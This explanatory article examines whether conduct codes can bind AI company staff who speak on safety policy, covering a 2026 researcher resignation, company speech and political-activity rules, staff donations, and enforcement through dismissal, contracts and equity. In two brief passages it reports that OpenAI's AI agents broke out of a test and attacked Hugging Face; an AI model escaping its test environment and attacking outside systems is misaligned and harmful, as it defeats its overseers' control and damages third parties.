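# Enforceability of conduct codes for AI developer staff who speak publicly about safety policy

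## Staff speech on AI safety policy and what enforcing a code involves

A conduct code is a written set of rules on how the members of an organisation or profession should behave. Civil servants, judges, stockbrokers and lawyers work under such codes, many of which restrict what they may say about public policy or do in politics. The people who build the most capable AI systems have no common code, but they play a large part in the debate over how governments should regulate AI, and many hold shares in the companies that regulation would affect. Whether a code could bind them depends on who could enforce it, and often only their employer could.

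Staff who speak publicly have different jobs and use different channels. Safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems under human control, mostly post on social media. Policy staff meet legislators and defend company positions in public. Chief executives have the widest choice of platform. For example, Dario Amodei, who runs Claude's developer, Anthropic, testified to a Senate committee in 2023 and publishes long essays on his own website. Former employees have less to fear from the company, though some still have something to lose. People in all these groups sign open letters, and some give money to political campaigns.

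### The Coxon resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast quantities of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that his complaint was narrower than it sounded. Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the competitive pressure around it, not fake, and argued that private companies should not decide on their own whether to develop such systems. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026)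 that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

Colleagues who had shared similar views only in private chats began to publish them. The Irish Times printed one Anthropic employee's message to others: "Jacob took the group chat public." Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend). Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*.

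The executives followed within days. On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries set common limits on progress, and that governments then try to reach terms with authoritarian states. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest labs took nine hours to endorse a slower pace. House Democrats demanded that a recess be cancelled so that Congress could pass AI rules, and Senator John Kennedy proposed a bill to require a "kill switch" in AI models. President Trump called the warnings a hoax.

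It is hard to say how much of this the resignation caused. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, had already signed a petition in July asking the US government to help pace automated AI development. Altman had said that month that developers might need to slow down voluntarily. In his essay, Amodei gives two other reasons for changing his mind. AI is playing a growing role in building its own successors, and in July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Coxon's posts probably influenced when the executives made their statements more than what they said.

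They also influenced debate much more than law. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined legislation. The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to humans. Two days later, in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) found no new laws or real enforcement, only a voluntary accord that the labs had signed at the White House in September.

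### Interests and inside knowledge

The first argument for putting such speakers under a code is their financial interest. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when their leaders called for a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) granted that Amodei's concern might be genuine, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion.

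The usual name for this suspicion is regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the firms under it at the expense of their rivals or the public. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI, made the charge in October 2025 in reply to a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who worked on policy. Sacks accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and held it "principally responsible" for a wave of state regulation that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

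Anthropic answered a week later with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), which defended the company's support for SB 53, California's transparency law for developers of the most capable models. Amodei wrote that the law exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption, and that harming startups would make no sense because they were among its most important customers. He added that Anthropic would prefer a single federal standard. This is a fair answer on startups, although some of SB 53's lighter reporting duties apply to smaller firms that train very large models. It doesn't settle the question of motive, because a person may sincerely believe in a danger and still profit from the rule meant to reduce it.

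Sacks renewed his criticism after the September essay. In a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down without waiting for the government. He argued that they had commercial reasons to do so, since they faced lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack and their customers wanted reliable models. In November he added that big labs could absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's proposed rules, while makers of small custom models could not. Safety advocates reply, as VandeHei and Allen note, that small models that anyone can download and alter also carry risks.

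Sacks also had financial interests in AI. His firm's portfolio includes stakes in SpaceX and many AI startups, and government ethics officials had required it to sell some, but not all, of its AI holdings, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Hoffman, who defended Anthropic in 2025 as "one of the good guys", is a partner at an investment firm that had backed the company. A rule that excluded everyone with a stake from the debate would leave few informed people in it.

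Even Coxon had mixed financial interests. According to the headline on the interview by Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he had given up his equity to leave. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that Anthropic staff must complete six months before their shares vest (become theirs to keep), and that he left two months short of that. He still owned shares in OpenAI, one of the two companies he was criticising. A duty to disclose such holdings would be easy to write into a code, but it is much harder to say what else the code should have required of him.

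The opposing worry is that a code would silence people who know things outsiders do not. Legislators have few other ways of learning such things. Amodei's November essay, for example, disclosed that Anthropic had recently pushed back its release schedule and had delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. Hubinger, who remarked on the missing plan, was in charge of producing one.

Insiders don't always draw on inside facts, though. Coxon said in the Axios interview that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with rivals. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he also rejects the label "whistleblower", saying he revealed no company secrets and only said in public what researchers say in private. Insiders have a clear advantage in reporting what happens inside their company and a smaller one in forecasting where the technology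 will go. They may have none in judging what Congress should do about it. A single post often mixes all three, so a code that restricts policy opinions is likely to restrict factual reports as well.

Some evidence suggests that staff were already holding back. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, said after the resignation that people had long avoided speaking too publicly because they were afraid of seeming alarmist. A code would add a fear of punishment. If it were vaguely worded, it would also deter speech that it permits, which lawyers call a chilling effect.

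### Three kinds of rule

Rules that could apply to this speech differ in what they forbid.

- An impartiality rule requires a person to treat competing policies or parties even-handedly, or to avoid appearing to take sides. Britain's Civil Service Code, for example, requires officials to serve governments of different parties equally well.
- A political-activity rule covers donating, campaigning, standing for office and advising candidates. The Hatch Act, a US statute, bars most federal employees from running in partisan elections.
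- A public-statement rule covers what a person may say in public, on whose behalf and with whose approval. A common company version allows only authorised staff to speak in the company's name.

The same act can break one of these rules without breaking the others. Amodei's September essay argues for one policy over others, so it would breach a strict impartiality rule. It supports no candidate, so a political-activity rule would not cover it. A public-statement rule would hardly restrict a chief executive who can approve his own statements.

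Rules on public statements also depend on separating statements made for the company from personal-capacity statements, which staff present as their own. AI staff often mix the two. Hubinger gave his estimate of extinction as what "I personally think", and in the same exchange told readers what "we" at Anthropic lacked. Amodei's essay appears on his personal website and uses the first person throughout, yet it commits Anthropic to letting outside evaluators in.

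### Five questions about enforcement

Whether anyone can enforce a rule of any of these kinds comes down to five questions.

1. Whom does the code bind? It might cover employees only, or directors, contractors and former staff as well. Coxon published his criticism along with his resignation, so a rule for serving employees would have had almost no time to operate on him.
2. What counts as a breach? "Obtain approval before speaking to a reporter" has a yes-or-no answer. "Be balanced" needs somebody to judge, and a supporter and an opponent of SB 53 would judge differently.
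3. Who can detect a breach? Anyone can read a post on X, but only the company knows whether the author had permission, and a private shareholding may be invisible to everyone except its owner.
4. Who has the right to act? Sacks could accuse Anthropic of fear-mongering in front of a very large audience, but that gave him no complaint to file and no body to file it with.
5. What sanction follows? The possibilities run from a reprimand through dismissal and loss of shares to a fine or the loss of a licence. The sanction has to matter to the person concerned. Dismissal is no threat to someone who is resigning.

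How strong a code is depends largely on who has the right to act on a breach. A code is legally binding when a statute, a regulation or the terms of a licence back it, so that a court, regulator or licensing board can act on a breach even if the employer would rather ignore it. Outside enforcement is action by a body that the company does not control.

A code backed only by the employer is usually part of a staff handbook or employment contract. The company can discipline or dismiss staff under it, and may be able to sue if the contract allows, but it can also do nothing. That discretion is a serious weakness in this field. Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed with him, which left the employer, the only possible enforcer, with little reason to act. When the speaker is the chief executive, they may also be the person who applies the code, unless the board steps in.

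The only penalties for breaking a code backed by reputation alone are criticism and lost trust. The September accord at the White House was roughly this kind of code, although it governs companies rather than their staff's speech. Amodei said of voluntary safety measures that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", and it is hard to see why voluntary rules on speech would do better.

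### At-will employment and the First Amendment

Two features of US law decide how much room an employer and a government each have.

The first is at-will employment, the default in every US state except Montana. An employer may dismiss a worker for no reason, or for any reason the law does not forbid. A company with at-will staff therefore needs no code to punish speech it dislikes. A code mostly gives staff advance notice of what the company is likely to punish, and they can cite it if the company treats two people differently. Forbidden reasons for dismissal include race, religion, and retaliation for a protected disclosure, which is a report of wrongdoing or danger that the employer may not legally punish. Some states protect political activity as well. British law requires a fair reason for dismissing anyone who has served a qualifying period, so a company with researchers in both London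 and San Francisco could not apply one code with equal force in both places.

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech, and the Fourteenth Amendment extends that limit to state and local government. Neither restrains private employers, so if Anthropic dismissed Hubinger over his post, he would have no First Amendment claim against the company, though he might have other claims. He would have a strong First Amendment claim against a federal law ordering AI researchers to be impartial about AI policy, because courts give speech on public questions their highest protection. The government would have to prove that the law served a compelling interest and restricted no more speech than necessary. The company can therefore restrict what its staff say more freely than could a public body trying to enforce a code against the company's wishes.

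Officials cannot easily restrict staff speech by pressuring the employer. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that government officials may not coerce private parties into punishing speech on the government's behalf. Governments have more latitude over their own employees' speech, so a rule that is lawful for a civil servant may be unconstitutional if a law imposes it on an engineer at OpenAI.

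## What AI companies' rules say about politics and public statements

Most written rules for AI staff come from their employers, and only some are public. Google, Meta and SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) have each published a general conduct code. OpenAI has published a policy on raising concerns and a short statement about politics. Anthropic appears to have published no conduct code for its staff. None of the published texts requires staff to be impartial in what they say about AI regulation.

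### Rules on public statements

Google has the loosest public-statement rule of the three companies with codes. In the January 2024 version of its code, Google tells staff not to reveal confidential information in outside communications, including social media posts, and not to give the impression that they speak for the company unless it has authorised them. They must also check with their manager and the communications department before agreeing to give a talk on Google's behalf. The *Code of Conduct* of Alphabet, Google's parent company, refers employees of subsidiaries to their own employer's code. Google's code probably covers researchers at Google DeepMind, because the lab cited it when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, surveyed developers about their whistleblowing policies in late 2025.

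Meta's *Innovating & Operating Responsibly* (2026) is stricter. Staff must make clear that their social media posts are personal opinions, pass press inquiries about Meta's business to the press office, and get any approval that company policy requires before speaking or writing for an outside audience. In one example, a technology blogger invites an employee who is respected in online AI forums to give an interview. Meta advises the employee to check a separate policy and, if necessary, submit a request so that the company can decide whether the interview "has business value to Meta". An interview in which a researcher planned to say that Meta's models were dangerous would probably not meet that standard.

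The strictest rule is in SpaceX's *Code of Business Ethics and Conduct* (2026), which took effect on 11 June as the company prepared to list its shares. Only authorised people may speak to the media or investors, and everyone else must make clear in public forums that they do not represent the company. A separate confidentiality section bans unauthorised online posts about the company's business, even under a pseudonym. An xAI engineer could therefore argue online for or against a law on AI testing, with a disclaimer, but could not describe how xAI tests its own models.

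OpenAI has published no general rule on who may speak and with whose approval. The closest it has is its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which lists leaking confidential information to the media as an example of misconduct. The policy also lets staff report concerns in good faith to outside authorities, including Congress and California's attorney general, without telling the company first. An appendix for staff in the European Union adds that EU law may protect disclosures to the media, but only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public. When it released the policy, OpenAI (2026) said that it distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which its confidentiality agreements bar current and former employees from doing. The company also told the Future of Life Institute that it uses non-disparagement clauses only where it and the employee have both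 agreed not to criticise each other.

All these rules restrict disclosing facts about the company more tightly than expressing opinions about policy. This may serve the public debate poorly, because it needs insiders' facts more than their policy advice. Companies have good reasons to protect their trade secrets, and OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX exempt reports to government agencies. But a regulator may keep such a report confidential, so the public would still hear mainly the opinions.

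### Rules on political activity

Only Meta has published substantial rules on employees' political activity. Meta requires approval before an employee runs for or holds political office, forbids staff to use company time or resources improperly for their own politics, and tells them to make clear that their political views are not Meta's. Only employees with the necessary experience and authority may contact officials about policy. In 2022 Meta restricted discussion of some political subjects at work, but Fortune (2022) reported that the limits did not apply to staff posts on outside social media.

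Google and Alphabet mention political contributions only as possible bribes to officials. SpaceX's code has no rule on politics.

OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on 1 June, is a permission more than a rule. It states that employees are free to take part in politics in their personal capacities, including by donating to candidates and political organisations or advising them, and that they then speak for themselves. It sets no cap on donations and no duty to disclose them or seek approval. OpenAI also stated that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". (A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, provided it does not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.)

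### Why none of these is an impartiality rule

Only Meta's rules address even-handedness. The company promises to help political parties use its products "neutrally" and never to favour one over another. This promise covers how staff treat parties as customers, so it would not stop a Meta researcher from campaigning for or against SB 53.

The main complaint about AI staff is that they have money at stake, but the codes' rules on conflicts of interest protect the company rather than the public. Google asks staff to consider whether an activity could benefit them "at the expense of Google". SpaceX defines a conflict as a personal interest that is, or may appear to be, adverse to the interests of "the Company as a whole". An engineer whose shares would rise if Congress adopted the law he recommends has no conflict under either rule, because his employer would gain too.

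Stricter rules may exist in documents that the companies have not released. The table includes the main ones that the published texts name.

| Company | Public-statement rule | Political-activity rule | Apparently not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No leaks of confidential information | None; staff may donate and advise in a personal capacity | "Behavior Spec" and employee handbooks |
| Anthropic | None published | None published | Any general conduct code |
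| Google | No speaking for the company without authority | None on private activity | Employee communications policy |
| Meta | Personal posts must be labelled; some speaking and writing needs approval | Approval to seek or hold office; personal politics kept separate from Meta | Political activities and lobbying policy; external engagements policy |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Only authorised staff speak to the media; no online discussion of the company's business | None | Employee handbook; guidelines for public disclosures |

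In late 2025, Anthropic and xAI told the Future of Life Institute that even their whistleblowing policies were private, although Anthropic expected to share more soon. If Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, stock exchange rules will require them to publish a code of conduct.

Outsiders learn of some rules only when somebody leaks them. According to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Said to Notify Employees of Quiet Period Ahead of IPO* (2025), SpaceX emailed staff in December 2025 to tell them not to discuss its planned share sale, including its growth or valuation, on social media, in interviews or at conferences.

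### Donations in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their staff gave heavily to both sides of the 2026 campaign over AI regulation. The largest network opposed to state regulation was Leading the Future, which backs candidates of both parties and says it wants federal rules in place of state ones. It planned to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Federal filings show that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna each gave it $12.5 million, according to Fearn's *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (2026). Together they supplied about a third of the $75.8 million that its main super PAC had received by the end of June, and they had pledged another $25 million. They also gave $25 million to a super PAC that supports President Trump, according to Gold's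 *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs*.

The two sides spent against each other in a congressional primary in New York in June, which Alex Bores narrowly lost. Bores had co-written the state's RAISE Act, which imposes safety and reporting duties on the largest AI developers. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him by Fearn's account, while groups that favoured stronger safeguards spent more than $19 million supporting him.

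Some OpenAI employees have donated money to oppose their company's president. Fearn reports that seven of them gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC created partly to counter Leading the Future. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of that. He also gave $200,000 to Dream NYC, a super PAC supporting Bores, and $28,000 to three candidates, because he thought four years of safety research might be wasted unless it led to binding rules.

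More people gave directly to candidates. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, analysed federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026 and found that 16 OpenAI employees had given $86,000 to Bores and 17 had given $93,000 to Scott Wiener, a Californian candidate for Congress. OpenAI's leaders had opposed Wiener's earlier AI safety bill. Sam Altman gave far less than Brockman. Mission Local found that he had given $7,000 to Senator Mark Warner, who had introduced a bill to regulate AI.

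Anthropic itself announced a $20 million donation on 12 February to Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards. Two super PACs, one Democratic and one Republican, work with the group and planned to support sympathetic candidates, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), so Anthropic had provided up to a quarter of its funds.

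On 21 July Anthropic (2026) announced a second gift of $20 million. It said both gifts were for public education and policy work, and that the group could not use them to influence the election of any candidate. This restricts how the group spends Anthropic's money, but a large gift for education still leaves it freer to spend other donors' money on campaigns.

In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, a political committee that backs candidates who support AI regulation, according to Mission Local. Five Anthropic employees gave the committee a total of $2.2 million, and another gave $790,000 to Dream NYC. Employees also made smaller donations directly to candidates, with 45 giving a total of $254,000 to Bores and 34 giving about $200,000 to Wiener. Google DeepMind staff gave at least $320,000 to federal races, including $250,000 from one software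 engineer to Public First. These totals end in June, before the main campaign for the November elections.

Anthropic also created a political action committee, AnthroPAC, in April. Staff can voluntarily contribute up to $5,000 a year each, and the committee gives to candidates of both parties. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) describes it as a way for the company to make campaign contributions, while Washington Examiner's *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties* describes it as a way for employees, "not the company itself", to donate. Both are partly right, since the money comes from staff but the company set up the committee.

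### Why companies leave staff free

OpenAI has defended its approach more fully than the others. In February its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told staff in a memo that the company allowed them to "express their ideological beliefs in terms of who they support". Gold reports that the company itself was not donating because it wanted to keep control of its political spending, and that Lehane thought AI policy should transcend party politics. Employees questioned him about Leading the Future at a meeting in May. In its public statement in June, OpenAI described the political activity of staff and of the company as "separate activities" and asked people to judge its policy views by what the company itself says and does. Meta likewise writes that its staff should be able to take part in politics outside work if they keep it separate from the company.

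There is a good case for this freedom, because a company that approved some causes and not others would be taking sides, and executives would probably favor causes that helped the business. Sneha Revanur, who runs the AI policy group Encode, told Fearn that she took the donations as a sign that people at OpenAI feel free to disagree openly with their bosses.

That freedom may depend more on the job market than on any policy. Zhao Li, who studies corporate political activity at New York University, told Mission Local that these employees are hard to replace and presumably have job security. Staff with less bargaining power might be more cautious under the same policy.

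People who are equally free to donate still have very unequal influence. The Brockmans' gifts to Leading the Future were more than a hundred times what the seven OpenAI employees gave to Guardrails Alliance. A ban on political donations would end that imbalance, but it would also stop the employees from donating, and some states' laws protecting workers' political activity would limit what a company could forbid.

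### What a personal-capacity statement claims

When someone at an AI company says they are acting in a personal capacity, they may mean that the company did not direct them, that they used their own money and time, or that their act does not necessarily reflect the company's position. They may also want listeners to infer that they are not acting for the company's benefit, although the phrase does not strictly mean this. A person can easily tell the truth about using their own money but give a misleading impression of the rest.

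A junior engineer can credibly claim to speak only for themselves, because they cannot commit the company to anything and legislators have little reason to treat their opinion as company policy. The claim is even more credible when the engineer donates against the president's side. Nobody would suppose that Cerón Uribe was carrying out OpenAI's lobbying plan. The independence of Anthropic employees who gave to the same causes as Amodei is harder to judge. They may have joined the company because they already held those views, but outsiders cannot distinguish their donations from loyalty to the boss.

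The claim is much weaker for a president or chief executive. OpenAI says that it does not direct Leading the Future or have any view into its operations, but Brockman helps run OpenAI and is one of the network's largest donors. He doesn't need instructions from OpenAI to know which laws would suit it. His spending is therefore some evidence of what the company's leaders want, whatever its official policy. Leading the Future also prefers national rules to state ones, which overlaps with OpenAI's support for a federal framework, although Lehane said that OpenAI had endorsed some state bills.

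A disclaimer does not remove a donation's effect on legislators either. A state legislator thinking of sponsoring a bill like the RAISE Act can see that OpenAI's president helped fund a multimillion-dollar campaign against one of its authors. That might discourage the legislator as much as money from OpenAI itself would.

SpaceX has acknowledged the same problem to investors, warning in its share prospectus that Elon Musk's statements could affect its business, share price and relationships with regulators "whether or not directly relating to us" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Just Told the SEC What Could Crash Its Stock Overnight*, 2026). Rules on speech can also work differently for a company's leaders. After SpaceX told staff to keep quiet about the share sale, Musk posted details of a business deal with Anthropic that were missing from the prospectus, according to Campbell's *Elon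 Musk’s Very Loud IPO Quiet Period*.

Amodei's position is similar to Brockman's, though his company has been more open about its own spending. He gave $1 million to Public First between Anthropic's two gifts to Public First Action. Calling it a personal donation would accurately describe whose money it was but give almost no indication of whether the company agreed. Anthropic gave $40 million in its own name. OpenAI can truthfully say that it gave nothing, although its president and his wife gave $50 million to political groups.

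### Making the claim more credible

A company could start by stating its own position on the same question. OpenAI's assurance that no outside group speaks for it leaves open whether it agreed with the campaign against Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act. Staying silent lets the company benefit from the campaign without answering for it. If OpenAI had said at the time that it supported the act or opposed the attacks on Bores, legislators would have had a reason to distinguish the company's position from its president's.

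A conduct code could also require senior staff to disclose their shareholdings and any political gifts above a certain size. Super PACs already report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but often months later, and non-profits such as Public First Action generally don't have to name theirs. Disclosure would let the audience judge an executive's interests, though it would not make the executive impartial.

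A third measure is to involve the board. Bruce Freed, who heads the Center for Political Accountability, a non-profit that campaigns for disclosure of corporate political spending, told Fearn that boards should weigh the reputational consequences when executives' personal politics overlap with the company's business. A board could go further and require its approval before an executive funds a group that campaigns on AI regulation. It could also bar that executive from making the company's decisions on bills the group is trying to influence. That restriction might work for Brockman, if someone else at OpenAI could run its policy work. It would hardly work for a chief executive such as Amodei, since deciding the company's position on AI regulation is a large part of his job.

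## How a company enforces its code: dismissal, contracts and shares

A company can enforce its rules by disciplining or dismissing staff, by suing them under an agreement they signed, or by limiting what they can do with their shares. Dismissal gives the company no control over what a person says afterward, but agreements and shares can give it some control for years.

| Tool | What the company must show | Who decides | Does it reach former staff? |
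|---|---|---|---|
| Discipline or dismissal | Usually nothing for at-will staff; good cause if a contract requires it | Managers, unless the employee sues | No |
| Confidentiality agreement | The person agreed to keep the information secret, then disclosed or misused it | Court or arbitrator | Yes, often indefinitely |
| Non-disparagement clause | The person agreed to the clause and made a critical statement that it covers | Court or arbitrator | Yes, for as long as the clause lasts |
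| Control over shares | The share plan allows the company to act | The company, unless the holder sues | Yes, while they hold shares it can restrict |

### From policy to dismissal

A case usually starts with a complaint or suspected leak under a written policy. Managers or security staff question the employee and search work accounts and devices, which normally belong to the company. They have less right to search personal phones. California generally bars employers from asking for access to personal social media, which its statute defines to include text messages, but makes an exception for misconduct investigations.

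The company then decides whether to warn the employee, impose a smaller penalty such as a lost bonus, or dismiss them. Handbooks often present these as a sequence, but most also let the company go straight to dismissal. An at-will employee has no general right to a warning or a hearing.

Some senior staff have contracts that allow dismissal only for good cause. Even then, the company may not have to prove that the employee broke the rule. In *Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall* (1998), the California Supreme Court held that an employer need only have concluded, honestly and reasonably, that the misconduct occurred, after an appropriate investigation that gave the employee notice of the allegations and a chance to respond. British tribunals apply a similar test to most misconduct dismissals. A company that kept its allegations vague would struggle to pass either test.

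### When a handbook is a contract

US courts may treat a handbook as a contract if it contains a definite promise that staff could reasonably rely on. In *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche* (1985), New Jersey's Supreme Court held that a manual promising dismissal only for cause could bind the company, unless it carried a clear and prominent disclaimer. Employers responded by adding disclaimers. California's courts also consider length of service and assurances from managers, but *Guz v. Bechtel* (2000) made it very hard for employees who had signed an at-will agreement to prove an implied promise of job security.

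A disclaimer that a handbook is not a contract also limits the company. In *Esparza v. Sand & Sea* (2016), a California appeals court refused to enforce an arbitration clause in an employee handbook, partly because the handbook included such a disclaimer. Companies therefore put duties they may want to enforce in court, such as confidentiality, into separate agreements that staff sign. If an AI company added an impartiality rule to an ordinary handbook, it could dismiss an engineer for breaking the rule but would struggle to recover damages from her.

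Promises that protect staff have the same weakness. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that an employer could withdraw an open-ended job-security policy after a reasonable time, with reasonable notice, and without taking away benefits that staff had already earned. The same rule would probably let an AI company withdraw a promise not to punish critics, although statutes that forbid retaliation would still apply.

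### Agreements that outlast the job

To win damages under a confidentiality agreement, a company has to show that the agreement covered the information, that the person disclosed it and that the disclosure caused harm. It can also ask a court to order the person to stop. If the information is a trade secret, the company can sue without any contract, but it must show that the secret had commercial value and that the company took reasonable steps to protect it. An account of how the company's newest model works would probably meet these tests, but an opinion about the chance of human extinction would not.

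A non-disparagement clause covers criticism itself, so a true statement can breach it, even though truth is a defence to defamation. Meta enforced one in March 2025 against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy executive who had written a critical memoir, *Careless People*. An arbitrator issued an emergency order that she stop promoting the book. The arbitrator relied on her severance agreement and did not decide whether her account was accurate. The order did not stop the publisher, which had not signed the agreement, and the book became a bestseller. She testified to a Senate subcommittee the following month.

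Companies usually ask departing employees to agree to such clauses in return for severance pay. Someone who can do without the money has little reason to sign, unless the company also controls something they already own.

### Control over shares

Shares make up much of the pay at AI companies, and staff normally lose any unvested shares when they leave. The California Supreme Court upheld this kind of forfeiture in *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009). The prospect of losing shares puts pressure on staff to stay, and perhaps to keep quiet, even if no rule restricts what they say.

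Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell. The company can usually block transfers to outsiders, and most staff can sell only when it arranges a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from employees. The company may choose who takes part and how much each person can sell. Some share plans also allow it to buy back or cancel vested shares. In each case the company acts first, and a former employee who objects has to pay for a lawsuit. A stock market listing would weaken this control, because staff could eventually sell to anyone.

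### OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements

Until May 2024 OpenAI used its control over shares to make departing staff promise silence. Staff held units that entitled them to part of the company's profits. Under documents they had accepted earlier, they had to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days of leaving or lose their vested units. The exit agreement containing the release also banned them from ever criticising OpenAI and from revealing that the ban existed. Vox, which reported the terms that month, found that OpenAI had given some departing employees only seven days to sign and had warned that it could bar anyone who refused to sign from future tender offers.

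The earlier documents mattered because a promise generally binds a person only if they get something in return, and a company gives people nothing new by letting them keep what they already own. OpenAI had made the units conditional from the start, so it had a better argument that the exchange was valid, though no court appears to have ruled on that argument.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign. He said he gave up his equity so that he could criticise the company in future, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. The New York Times put his stake at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. Because he had not signed, he was free to describe the choice the company had given him.

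The day after the first Vox report, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents from 2023 that carried his signature and gave OpenAI broad power to cancel units. The signature doesn't prove that he had read the relevant pages, but it shows that the power came from the company's founding papers rather than from its personnel department. Within days OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested units and released them from their non-disparagement clauses, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

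In June, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* remarked that they gave few details about those concerns. In July, whistleblowers said they had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegal, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024). OpenAI was by then revising its contracts, according to The Decoder's *U.S. Senators demand details on OpenAI's safety practices and working conditions*.

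The threat may have worked even though OpenAI never carried it out. Departing employees could not know the company would back down, and the ban on mentioning the agreement made it hard for them to discuss it with each other. Publicity ended the arrangement in about a week, but only after someone had been willing to risk most of his wealth.

### Anthropic's promise

In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's past severance agreements also contained non-disparagement clauses. He wrote that the company was removing the clauses from its standard agreements, that anyone who had signed one could say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce one against a person who raised safety concerns.

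That October, Anthropic added a similar promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages risks from its models. It promised not to impose non-disparagement terms on job candidates, employees or former employees in ways that could discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns about Anthropic. Any non-disparagement clause it did use would not bar signers from raising such concerns or require them to keep the clause secret.

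Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, and it can do so without staff consent. A former employee is therefore safer relying on a written release, or on the wording of her own agreement, than on a promise that may not appear in the current version. The promise also leaves confidentiality duties in place, and a company could argue that criticism of its lobbying or its executives' honesty is not a safety concern.

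### The October 2026 dismissals

Around 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to examine its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Balesni had also worked on that investigation and was trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning humans cannot read. Wang was a program manager on the safety team and had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up.

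All three researchers had expressed alarm in public while employed at OpenAI. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi quotes a post in which Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

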